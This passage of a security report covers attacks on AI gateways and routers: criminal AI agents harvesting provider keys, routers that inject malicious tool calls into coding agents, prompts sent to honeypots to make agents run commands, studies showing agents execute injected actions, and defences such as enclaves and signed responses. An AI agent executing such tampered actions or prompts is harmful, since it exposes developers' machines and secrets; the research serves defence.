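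A listing shows that someone has exploited a flaw, but not how many victims there were. Wiz ran decoys, which imitate a vulnerable server and record what visitors do, and caught people using both the MCP login flaw and CVE-2026-42271. They used the second to install cryptocurrency miners. Other intruders went straight for the master key in the running program's memory, which required a good knowledge of how LiteLLM works. Some also checked which model the gateway was connected to, presumably to judge whether its keys were worth stealing.

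In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026) describe much the same mixture. Attackers broke into LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials, made sure they could get back in and mined cryptocurrency. Mining makes no use of the provider keys stored on a gateway, which suggests that many of these intruders take over any server they can find.

In late October Vectoral, which sells fraud detection to AI companies, put 14 decoys online that imitated LiteLLM and two programs for running models. Lenhard (2026) reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* that the first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses, or about 1,100 requests per decoy per day. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were for information such as lists of models and version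 numbers. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate text.

These numbers measure attempts on servers built to look carelessly configured, and a well-configured gateway would block most such attempts. But they show that an owner can't assume a badly configured gateway will go unnoticed.

### AI agents that search for keys

Amazon caught some of these searchers with a few decoys that posed as servers offering free access to a model between 3 October and 5 November. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, wrote that AI agents connected to the decoys and sent requests containing the working memory of criminal campaigns. The attackers were using the decoys to run their agents, so Amazon received every instruction and finding that the agents sent.

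The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program that breaks into computer systems with little human help. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests and withdrew it on 8 October after criminals began using it, but copies still circulate. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. ARTEX has no model of its own and must call one from an outside provider, so its users need steady access to inference.

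Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), a summary of Amazon's findings, describes a campaign that used AI agents to steal provider keys. The agents searched the internet for LiteLLM, One API, Dify and similar tools, took the keys inside and tested them. They added the working keys to a shared pool, which supplied a gateway that the attackers used to power further searches.

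The agents also graded what they found: level 1 was a lead, level 2 was a key that made a successful call, and level 3 was a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend. They treated keys that had been public for more than 30 days as nearly worthless, presumably because most owners would have cancelled them by then.

They exploited ordinary weaknesses: default administrator passwords (including LiteLLM's example master key), management pages with no login, unfinished installations that anyone could claim, and publicly known flaws. An owner could have fixed most of these in an afternoon.

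Amazon wrote of "hundreds of targets", not all of which were necessarily victims. Most of the evidence comes from the agents' own notes, and language models sometimes record successes they haven't had. But the grading system required a working call before a key reached level 2, so level 2 entries are more believable than the leads.

Other groups want the same credentials. The Hacker News reported in July on NadMesh, a network of hijacked computers that searches for exposed AI services. Its operator claimed on a dashboard to have 3,811 different Amazon keys, though criminals have reason to inflate such totals.

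### Langflow, Kestra and other orchestration layers

LiteLLM's record looks bad partly because it is popular, and researchers and attackers both look where the users are. Orchestration layers had similar trouble.

Langflow, a program for building agents and chains of model calls, is the clearest case. Amazon found the ARTEX agents using a Langflow flaw from 2025 (CVE-2025-3248, fixed in version 1.3.0). Two more flaws, CVE-2026-19285 and CVE-2026-19286, appeared in August 2026. The second let an attacker run code on the server without logging in, according to ThreatCluster's *CISA Adds Seven Exploited Vulnerabilities; IBM Warns of Langflow OSS Flaws*.

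Kestra, which runs automated workflows, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 that let strangers run their own workflows (CVE-2026-49869). FireCompass (2026), a security-testing company, reported that attackers were using the flaw to take remote control of servers and install cryptocurrency miners. CISA listed it on the same day as LiteLLM's MCP flaw. The ARTEX agents also used a flaw in RAGFlow, a tool for building applications that answer questions from a company's documents (CVE-2026-28797, fixed in version 0.25.0). Brandefense (2026), another security company, groups LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra as targets for the theft of provider keys.

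There is less evidence on Dify and n8n. Amazon named Dify as a target, but the two known flaws on its list were in Langflow and RAGFlow. Amazon didn't name n8n, but that is weak evidence that n8n is safer, since n8n holds the same kinds of credentials.

Unlike simple gateways, agents can also be attacked through the text they receive, because they act on it. Wiz's decoys for LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED received prompts apparently written to make an agent run a command on its own server. Wiz inferred the prompts' wording from what happened on the machines afterwards, but some of the attempts succeeded in installing a miner. Updating the software may not stop these attacks, since an agent that runs commands is doing what its owner set it up to do.

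The problem reached companies that build AI tools as well as those that use them. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) refers to nine disclosed incidents at platforms for AI developers in October alone. Wiz links these incidents to the growth of attacks run by agents.

Most of the flaws are old kinds of mistake. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck told Palmer that Check Point's findings were "familiar application security failures". According to Wiz, many AI tools, including Flowise and Langflow, come with login turned off by default. LiteLLM's example master key reflects the same common practice of making software easy to install and leaving the owner to secure it.

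## Can a router read or change what passes through it, and can that be prevented?

An intruder who controls a gateway can steal its keys and can also copy or change prompts and answers, because they pass through the gateway in plain text. A company that runs a hosted router can do the same to its customers' traffic.

### Why web encryption stops at the router

Web connections normally use TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser. TLS stops outsiders from reading or altering data between two machines, and it proves to an application that it has reached the machine it asked for. When an application uses a router, that machine is the router, so the encrypted connection ends there. Stricter checks of the router's identity don't help, because they only confirm that the application has reached the router it chose.

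A router receives traffic in plain text because someone entered its address in a settings page, so it doesn't have to break the encryption or forge a certificate, as an ordinary eavesdropper would. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 25 popular agents and chat programs where such a setting made sense, and 23 let users supply their own key or address. They argue that people who use a router agree to let it read their traffic but not to let it change answers. In practice, users can't permit only reading, because providers don't sign their answers and agents can't check where an answer came from.

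Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its access from a larger aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company that hosts the model. All four see the text, but the developer knows only about the reseller.

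That text can include secrets from the files a coding agent is working on or from its tool output. A router that only copies secrets leaves the traffic unchanged, so its customers can't tell unless someone later uses the secrets.

### Why a changed answer is more dangerous to an agent

A person may doubt, check or ignore a doctored answer, but an agent may carry it out within seconds. Luo and colleagues describe an answer as a pair, *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the text a person reads and *c* is the action the agent's software performs. On a direct connection to the provider, it is safe to assume that the model produced *c*. Behind a router, the agent performs any *c* that arrives in a valid format.

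Coding agents are the most exposed because their commands usually run with the developer's permissions. A single changed command could read the developer's keys, install software or alter the code of a product that other people use.

The harm can also be hard to see. Luo and colleagues sent requests to five models through their own router, which made the code in the answers less secure. They tested each model on 100 programming problems from the APPS benchmark. With the interference, 62.4% of solutions passed the public tests, and 99.7% of those contained the weakened code. Without it, 65.4% passed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have noticed almost nothing.

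They repeated the experiment with real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. A hidden security test failed in 69% of attempts, compared with 10.5% without interference. The 69% figure probably overstates the risk for an average bug fix, because they used only the 12 of 18 bugs where a change of this kind was feasible.

### How many routers alter traffic?

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic count in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu (another Chinese marketplace) and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

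Crosley describes how they tested each router. They opened an account and ran a coding agent through the router on realistic programming tasks in an isolated environment. They let the agent carry out every action that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They also gave the routers access to Amazon credentials that trigger an alert when someone uses them, and to the key to a cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

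| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put harmful code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Concealed this behaviour until certain conditions arose | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers put harmful code into answers, and about 4% used a planted Amazon credential. Liu and colleagues counted a router in the top row only if it replaced an action with a command or software package under an attacker's control, so the row excludes harmless rewriting.

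The true numbers are probably higher. One of the two evasive routers acted maliciously only after its first 50 requests, and the other only in certain kinds of project where the agent ran without human approval. A short test would have missed both, and other routers may have had conditions the researchers never met. The study also couldn't detect a router that copied credentials without using them. But because routers form chains, some of those in the table may have been run by honest businesses that bought their access from a dishonest one.

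These figures are weak evidence about the routers that most businesses use. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, where people look for cheap access or for models that providers don't offer in their region. Most of the free routers were based on two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues left out enterprise services and routers that require an invitation. The result for paid routers is also very uncertain. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, one bad router among them would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

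In a newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 hosted routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. These were closer to the services a Western developer might choose: to be included, most had to have an English interface and accept a credit card or PayPal. They screened 3,332 answers to requests for code and installation instructions and found no confirmed harmful additions.

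This doesn't contradict the earlier study. If 2% of all routers inserted harmful code, a sample of 20 would contain none about two-thirds of the time. The requests were also single questions without real tools or credentials, so they might not have triggered a router that inserts code only for agents.

Wu and colleagues did find less dramatic problems. Four routers returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them, though none did when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Seven of the ten cheaper routers gave answers that differed noticeably in accuracy from the official model's, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A router that secretly used a cheaper model would produce this result, but so might one that changed the settings or added instructions. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

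### Honest routers with compromised suppliers

Liu and colleagues also showed how an apparently harmless router can expose its users. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators visit. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see the contents of more than seven coding sessions.

The researchers then set up poorly secured routers as decoys at 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. Outsiders broke in and connected the decoys to working chains, which sent real customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens. That traffic included 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions.

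In 401 of those 440 sessions (91%), the agent could act without asking permission, so an attacker in the researchers' position could have run commands on those developers' machines immediately. People who use the cheapest routers may be less cautious than most, so this share may not be typical of all developers. The decoys also show that LLMjacking creates a risk besides the bill, because when criminals resell access through stolen keys or hijacked gateways, the buyers' prompts and secrets pass through systems that several strangers may control.

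### What agents do behind a dishonest router

In July, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would act on what bad routers send, which a count of those routers doesn't show. Their paper, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, covers four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The agents worked on three tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real problems reported on GitHub.

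Fu and colleagues wrote 400 harmful actions by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running malicious code, writing faulty code, leaking private data and compromising the software supply chain. They recorded a normal run of each task, then replayed the model's answers through their own router and inserted one harmful action at a random point. Because the rest of the answers stayed the same, any difference in behaviour came from the insertion and not from the model's usual variation. Each configuration had 1,200 runs, one for every combination of action and task.

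None of the agents blocked any harmful actions at any of the four degrees of subtlety that Fu and colleagues tried, whether the settings were the most permissive or more restrictive. Claude Code's planning mode, in which the agent should only read files, didn't help because the restriction was an instruction to the model, and the router could change the model's answer before it reached the agent. Some settings had a model review each action first, but the review requests went through the same malicious router.

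The developer would have had little reason to suspect anything, because the share of tasks Claude Code completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points across four models.

Fu and colleagues then added two defences on the developer's side. A list of permitted web domains and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the harmful actions. Review by a separate model, which they reached without using the router, stopped 39% to 64%. Both defences also blocked harmless actions, which made up 30% to 44% of everything the list blocked and 9% to 53% of what the reviewing models blocked.

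Liu and colleagues got a much better result with a similar list, which stopped every harmful sample and wrongly blocked only 1% of harmless commands. This is probably because their samples all involved downloads or installations, which such a list can check, while a quarter of Fu and colleagues' samples were faulty code, which needn't mention any domain or package. When Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about the list, the attacker got past it every time.

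The agents' complete failure is less surprising than it sounds, because an agent can't tell from a changed answer that the model didn't write it. The study doesn't show how well human approval works, because Fu and colleagues wanted to measure automated behaviour and left out Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks the user for permission. A developer who reads each command would presumably catch some of the cruder malicious ones. Three tasks and hand-written attacks are too narrow to predict rates in practice, but they are enough to show that an agent's own safeguards can't be relied on behind a dishonest router.

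### Running the router in an attested enclave

One solution is to stop the operator from seeing the plain text. An attested enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides its memory from the machine's operator and can prove which code it is running. Xie and colleagues used one to build AEGIS, a router designed on the assumption that its operator is hostile, so the design also covers an intruder who has taken over the server.

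The operator first publishes the source code of the part that handles plain text. The customer, or the customer's coding agent, reviews the code, builds it and computes a fingerprint of the result. At the start of each session, a small program on the customer's machine requests a statement from the enclave, signed by the processor, that identifies the code it is running. The statement includes a fresh random number, so the operator can't reuse an old statement, and it is tied to the encrypted connection in use. If the statement doesn't match the customer's fingerprint, the program sends nothing.

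If it does match, the request goes into the enclave encrypted. The rest of the router runs outside the enclave, checking the customer's login and choosing which provider account to use. The enclave takes the provider's address from a fixed list, so the operator can't send the text elsewhere. It forwards the request and the answer unchanged, and reports only figures such as token counts and response times to the outside.

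Xie and colleagues prove that the operator can't read the text, change it or send it to an unapproved address if the enclave hardware, the encryption and the reviewed code are sound. The operator can still make a request fail. In tests, all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

The protection adds very little delay. For a small request, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same forwarding software outside an enclave. A model call in the tests took about a second. The delay was longer for large requests, at 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

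AEGIS leaves several things exposed:

- **Provider keys.** The router stores them outside the enclave, so an intruder could still steal them all. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting them with a key that only the enclave holds, but haven't built this.
- **Sizes and timing.** The operator sees how long each message is, when it arrives, and which account and provider it uses. Earlier research recovered some text from the sizes and timing of encrypted answers alone.
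- **Flaws in the hardware or the code.** Researchers have broken enclaves before. The signed statement also proves only which code is running, so someone has to check that the code is honest. Xie and colleagues kept the central part to 851 lines to make this feasible. When they planted ten faults in a test version, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

For a company, the biggest drawback of AEGIS may be that it does much less than a normal gateway. It doesn't translate between providers' formats, and it can't scan prompts for personal data or keep a copy of them. A company that used AEGIS would have to do this work on the machines where its applications run, or add code to the enclave, which would make the enclave harder to review.

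AEGIS is a prototype that Xie and colleagues ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Other gateways with enclaves are already available, including commercial services from RedPill and Phala Network and an open-source gateway from OpenGradient. According to Xie and colleagues, these gateways put more complex software in the enclave and let customers check it only after they have sent their text. Counted the same way, OpenGradient's gateway has 10,434 lines of code to review, compared with 1,236 for AEGIS.

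*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* describes another Nitro prototype, built for gateways whose routing choices change too often to fix in advance. After each request finishes, the customer gets a signed record, tied to the complete answer, that shows which permitted route the request took.

### Having the provider sign its answers

A provider could instead sign its answers and let the customer check the signatures. Email already works somewhat like this under a standard called DKIM. The sender's mail server signs each message, so the recipient's server can detect changes made on the way.

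Luo and colleagues adapted the idea for agents in a system called sign-c. A program at the provider's end signs the actions in each answer, and a small program beside the agent checks the signature before the agent does anything. The signature covers

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

where *s* identifies the session, *t* is the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request and *c* is the set of actions in the answer. The session and turn prevent a router from reusing an old answer, and including the request prevents it from attaching an answer to a different question. *H* computes a short fingerprint.

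Honest routers often rearrange the fields of an answer or change its spacing, which would make a check of a signature over the exact bytes fail. The function κ avoids this by first reducing the answer to a standard form that contains only what affects the agent's behaviour: which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs, and why the model stopped.

A router without the provider's secret signing key can't produce a valid signature for a changed action. Removing the signature would also be detected, because the checking program is set up in advance to expect one from this provider. The router can either forward the actions unchanged or visibly block them.

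In the tests, sign-c rejected all the altered answers and none of 694 genuine ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of the time the model took to answer.

Signing the actions doesn't protect the rest of the answer, so a router could still change the explanation a person reads. An agent that runs code from ordinary text would need a signature that covers that text too. Signing also doesn't hide the prompt or answer from the router. Sign-c has an encryption layer that can hide them, but then the company's gateway can't scan or record them, as with AEGIS.

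The customer also needs a trustworthy way to get the provider's public key, which the program uses to check signatures. The check is worthless if the router's operator supplies both the key and the program.

It is less clear how well signing would work with a typical company gateway. Luo and colleagues tested rearranged fields and changed spacing, but not translation between providers' formats, which is one of the main reasons to use a gateway. They also didn't test answers that arrive piece by piece, as most chatbots' answers do. If a gateway switched to another provider during an outage, the agent would reject the answer unless it already had that provider's key.

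The main obstacle is that providers have to take part. Luo and colleagues used their own signing program in place of a provider's and ran the system on new-api, a popular open-source router. No major provider appears to sign its tool calls yet. Liu and colleagues knew of none when they wrote their April study, and Crosley repeated the finding in October after rereading the study. Luo and colleagues say they reported the problem to agent makers, including Anthropic, and proposed a fix.

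*AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposed signing standard for model providers, lists a trusted gateway or an enclave as alternatives if the provider doesn't sign. A gateway's signature would protect much less well against a break-in than the provider's, because an intruder who controlled the gateway could sign altered answers, much as LiteLLM's pipeline signed the poisoned release in October. In Guan's account, the remaining work on provider signatures is mostly practical: agreeing how customers find the right keys, writing guidance for gateways, and testing that different companies' software produces matching results.

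## Can a stolen gateway credential lead to model weights?

A stolen gateway credential can lead to model weights only if it gives read access to wherever they are stored. A typical provider key doesn't, because it is for a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. In no publicly known case has anyone taken the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) through a gateway.

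Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online shortly after Meta shared the files with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early version of a model. In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders.

### What different credentials open

| Stolen credential | What it gives | Are weights in reach? |
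|---|---|---|
| Provider key for a closed model | Answers, and sometimes the account's stored files and training jobs | Almost never |
| Provider key that reaches unreleased or private models | Answers from models that outsiders aren't supposed to use | Almost never |
| Cloud credential | Whatever its owner allowed, possibly including storage | Yes, if it can read storage that holds weights |
| Credential inside an AI lab's network | Whatever the lab's internal permissions allow | Possibly, if it reaches the systems that store or run the models |

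A provider key for a closed model can give a thief more than inference access. Many providers let customers upload files and fine-tune a model, or train it further, on their own examples. Depending on the key's permissions, a thief may be able to read those files, which can include sensitive customer conversations or internal documents, or start new training jobs at the owner's expense. But the provider of a closed model keeps the fine-tuned weights on its servers, as it does the original weights. Some companies that host open-weight models let customers download their fine-tuned weights, so a stolen provider key could be enough to take them.

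A model's answers can also reveal a little about its weights. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues sent carefully chosen requests to two small OpenAI models and recovered one layer from each, which is far too little to make a working copy. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder.

Thieves have so far used stolen provider keys to get answers from models. The criminals whose AI agents Amazon observed in the autumn of 2026 pooled their stolen keys for this purpose, and the published accounts of those campaigns mention no stolen weights.

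A cloud credential is a more realistic route, because it may give access to storage as well as models. Both poisoned LiteLLM releases collected cloud credentials, and some of the owners probably kept fine-tuned models in the same accounts. After the October release, Wiz saw someone looking for inference access by checking which AI models the stolen accounts could call. No victim has reported losing weights, but that is only mildly reassuring, since a company might never find out unless it kept records of who read its storage and someone checked them.

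### An invented example

Imagine an insurance company that runs a gateway on a rented cloud machine. The company has taken an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and fine-tuned it on years of claims. It keeps the resulting files in its cloud storage, and a separate machine runs the model. An intruder breaks into the gateway and finds three secrets:

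- **A provider key for a closed model.** The intruder can send requests at the company's expense until someone cancels the key. The closed model's weights stay with its developer.
- **A token for a model hub.** A hub, such as Hugging Face, is a website where developers share weights. The company uses this token to download public models, and it can't open anything private, so it gives the intruder nothing that isn't already available.
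- **A cloud role.** This is the set of permissions attached to the gateway's machine. It lets the gateway call models hosted by the cloud company and write logs to storage.

The intruder can copy the company's fine-tuned model only if the gateway's role has read access to the storage that holds the weights. If the role can only call models and write logs, the weights are out of reach even to an intruder who controls the whole gateway. But suppose an engineer once gave the role read access to all the company's storage to fix a problem quickly. The model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the intruder could copy it in about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second.

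The same permission can exist in less obvious forms. An attacker with a role that can change permissions or create new accounts can use it to get read access. A hub token that opens the company's private models would expose the weights if the company kept a copy on the hub. And if the gateway's machine ran the model, the weight files would already be on its disk.

A gateway that only forwards requests needs permission to call a model, but not to read the model's files. The company could therefore remove the read access without breaking the gateway.

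The loss in this example would be real but limited. Anyone can already download the original model, so the intruder would gain only the company's fine-tuning and perhaps fragments of the claims the model had memorised.

### The leaked xAI keys

In 2025, two leaked keys gave outsiders access to private models at xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot. Neither key is known to have leaked through a gateway, but stealing either one from a gateway would have given the same access.

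GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for secrets, found the first key on 2 March 2025. An xAI employee had published it by mistake in a settings file on GitHub. GitGuardian automatically emailed the employee, but the key kept working. About two months later Philippe Caturegli, a security researcher, found it independently and wrote about it on LinkedIn.

GitGuardian then found that the key gave more access than an ordinary customer's. Anyone holding it could send requests to released versions of Grok, as well as an unreleased version, a research version, and private models with names such as "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key worked for at least 60 fine-tuned and private models.

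On 30 April GitGuardian sent its report to xAI's safety address. Twelve hours later xAI asked it to resubmit the report through a bug bounty programme. Within a few more hours the public code had disappeared from GitHub and the key had stopped working.

The main danger was what the models might have revealed in their answers. A model sometimes repeats parts of its training data, so one trained on a company's internal documents can disclose them to anyone who asks the right questions. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that xAI appeared to have fine-tuned some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla. This was an inference, mostly from the models' names, because GitGuardian reported the key without querying the models. xAI didn't comment.

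Carole Winqwist, also of GitGuardian, suggested that an attacker might have been able to alter a model or plant code in xAI's products. GitGuardian's account and the KrebsOnSecurity article both describe a key that let its holder send requests. Neither describes anyone altering a model or planting code, or any sign that the key could download weights.

A second key leaked that July. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* reports that an employee of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, accidentally uploaded it to GitHub with a script for an AI agent. The key gave access to at least 52 models, including the newest version of Grok, which xAI had already released.

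These leaks matter more to a model developer than the theft of an ordinary customer's key, because an outsider could have studied a model before its release, perhaps before the company had finished testing it or adding safeguards. But xAI still held the weights, and cancelling the key ended the access.

### The Mercor breach

The March attack on LiteLLM came closer to the leading AI labs through Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company supplying that data may need to know what a lab wants its next model to learn, which is information the lab's competitors would want.

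Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that the company confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the poisoned LiteLLM releases. Mercor said it had moved quickly to contain the breach and that outside investigators were examining it, but it didn't answer specific questions about who had taken what.

Most of the detail comes from Lapsus$, a criminal gang that steals data and demands money for it. Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets, and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. The samples make it likely that the gang had some real data, but they don't confirm the total it claimed.

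The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the four terabytes down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These figures come from court filings and the hackers. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleges that the breach exposed the personal information of more than 40,000 people.

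The labs worried instead that the theft had exposed how they train models. According to The Next Web, the stolen material may have included AI companies' criteria for choosing training data, their instructions for labelling it, and their training strategies. This information could help a competitor for longer than a stolen provider key, because a lab can replace a key in minutes but can't undo the disclosure of its methods. The competitor would still have to train its own model. Mercor supplied data, so it had no obvious need for its customers' weights, and neither its statement nor the claims that Nolan and The Next Web report mention weights.

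TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, which cites WIRED, reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach. OpenAI continued its projects but began checking whether the breach had exposed its training data. According to Benzinga, OpenAI said the breach didn't affect its users' data. Anthropic had not commented publicly on its own exposure by 4 April.

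It is still unclear how the thieves got from LiteLLM to Mercor's files. Researchers at Wiz said TeamPCP, the group linked to the poisoned releases, had recently started working with Lapsus$, so one group may have passed stolen credentials to the other. Mercor hasn't said which credential opened its systems, or whether it used LiteLLM as a shared gateway or only as a library in its own programs. The breach is therefore good evidence of how far a poisoned release can reach, but weaker evidence of the danger of pooling keys in a gateway.

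### How outsiders used Claude Mythos

Later in April, some news reports connected the Mercor data to a more alarming incident. On 7 April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. About 40 companies got access so they could fix their own software first.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, which makes it much more credible than an anonymous claim alone.

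The group seems to have needed both permission to enter a system where the model was available and the model's address within it. One member's work for an Anthropic contractor provided at least part of the access. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reports that the group then made an "educated guess" about the address based on how Anthropic had named other models' addresses.

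*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links that guess to Mercor. Citing Bloomberg, it reports that the group knew about Anthropic's past practices from data that other hackers had taken from Mercor. This is plausible, since Mercor worked for Anthropic and had lost data only weeks before, but it appears to rest on Bloomberg's reporting alone. Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and did not name a vendor.

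Even if the report is right, the Mercor data only helped the group work out the model's address. The group also needed permission to connect, which seems to have come from the contractor. The poisoned LiteLLM release may have contributed to the Mythos incident, but no public evidence suggests that the group used a key stolen from a gateway to access the model.

There is no sign that the group obtained the weights. Everything in the news reports, including the live demonstration, is consistent with people sending requests to a model that ran on someone else's machines. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond the vendor's environment. That statement came early in the investigation and doesn't mention weights.

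Access to a model like Mythos can be dangerous even without the weights, because a person can use its answers to search for flaws in other people's software. The group reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have got in if a random online forum could, but he offered no evidence. He argued more convincingly that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. Any of their logins could have given an outsider access to the model, as could any gateway that held a key for it.

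### Credentials inside a lab's network

A credential that works inside an AI lab is the most dangerous kind, because the weights of closed models are on the lab's systems. The danger depends on what else the credential gives access to. At LiteLLM, a token that an intruder took from an internal agent platform in October gave write access to every repository the company owned. If a lab gave a similar token access to its model storage, an intruder could steal the weights in the same way.

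A recent intrusion at Anthropic seems to have stopped well short of model weights. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a summary of a single news report, says researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached some data in its sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, Slack messages, and pay and job offer details. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

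Anthropic also said the researchers hadn't accessed source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. If so, a break-in at a lab's business systems doesn't necessarily give access to its models. It is less clear what a hostile intruder could have done with the same access, because security researchers often stop once they have shown that a problem exists, and a spy would have had reason to keep going.

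Employees are another route, since those with legitimate access to valuable files don't need to break into a gateway. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

### Distillation as a partial substitute for weights

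Someone who can't steal a model's weights can still train another model on its answers, which developers call distillation. The stronger model is the teacher and the one that learns from it is the student.

A developer first writes or collects a large set of requests, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. The developer then discards poor answers, often with the help of another program, and trains the student on what remains. If the requests are *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and the teacher's answers are *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, a common form of this training adjusts the student's weights θ to minimise

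*L*(θ) = −∑ log *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

where *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer to that request. The value of *L* falls as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. The teacher's weights appear nowhere in the formula, so inference access is all that a developer needs.

A model can be trained on a small set of another model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and put together 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B.

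Qwen2.5-72B was already large and capable, which is partly why a few thousand examples were worth using. Distillation works best for improving selected skills in a student model that already has most of the necessary knowledge. Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Another team used an OpenAI model to write plans for coordinating AI agents, then trained a smaller model on the plans. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was that one expensive request could be used repeatedly.

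A distilled model is worth less than stolen weights. Someone who copies the weights gets the whole model, including abilities nobody thought to test. A student model learns mainly what the requests covered, and its developer still has to pay for training. According to the Reuters article, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who relied on distillation too much would become dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

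The original developer has no control over a distilled model, a danger distillation shares with stolen weights. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that distillation let companies deliberately remove security protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A student model may learn a dangerous skill from the teacher model's answers without learning when to refuse, and the teacher's provider can't monitor how people use the student.

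### The accusations of September 2026

American AI companies had complained about distillation for months before the government published a detailed accusation. Lawfare reports that in February Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which might not stand out. Google described an attack of 100,000 requests to its Gemini model.

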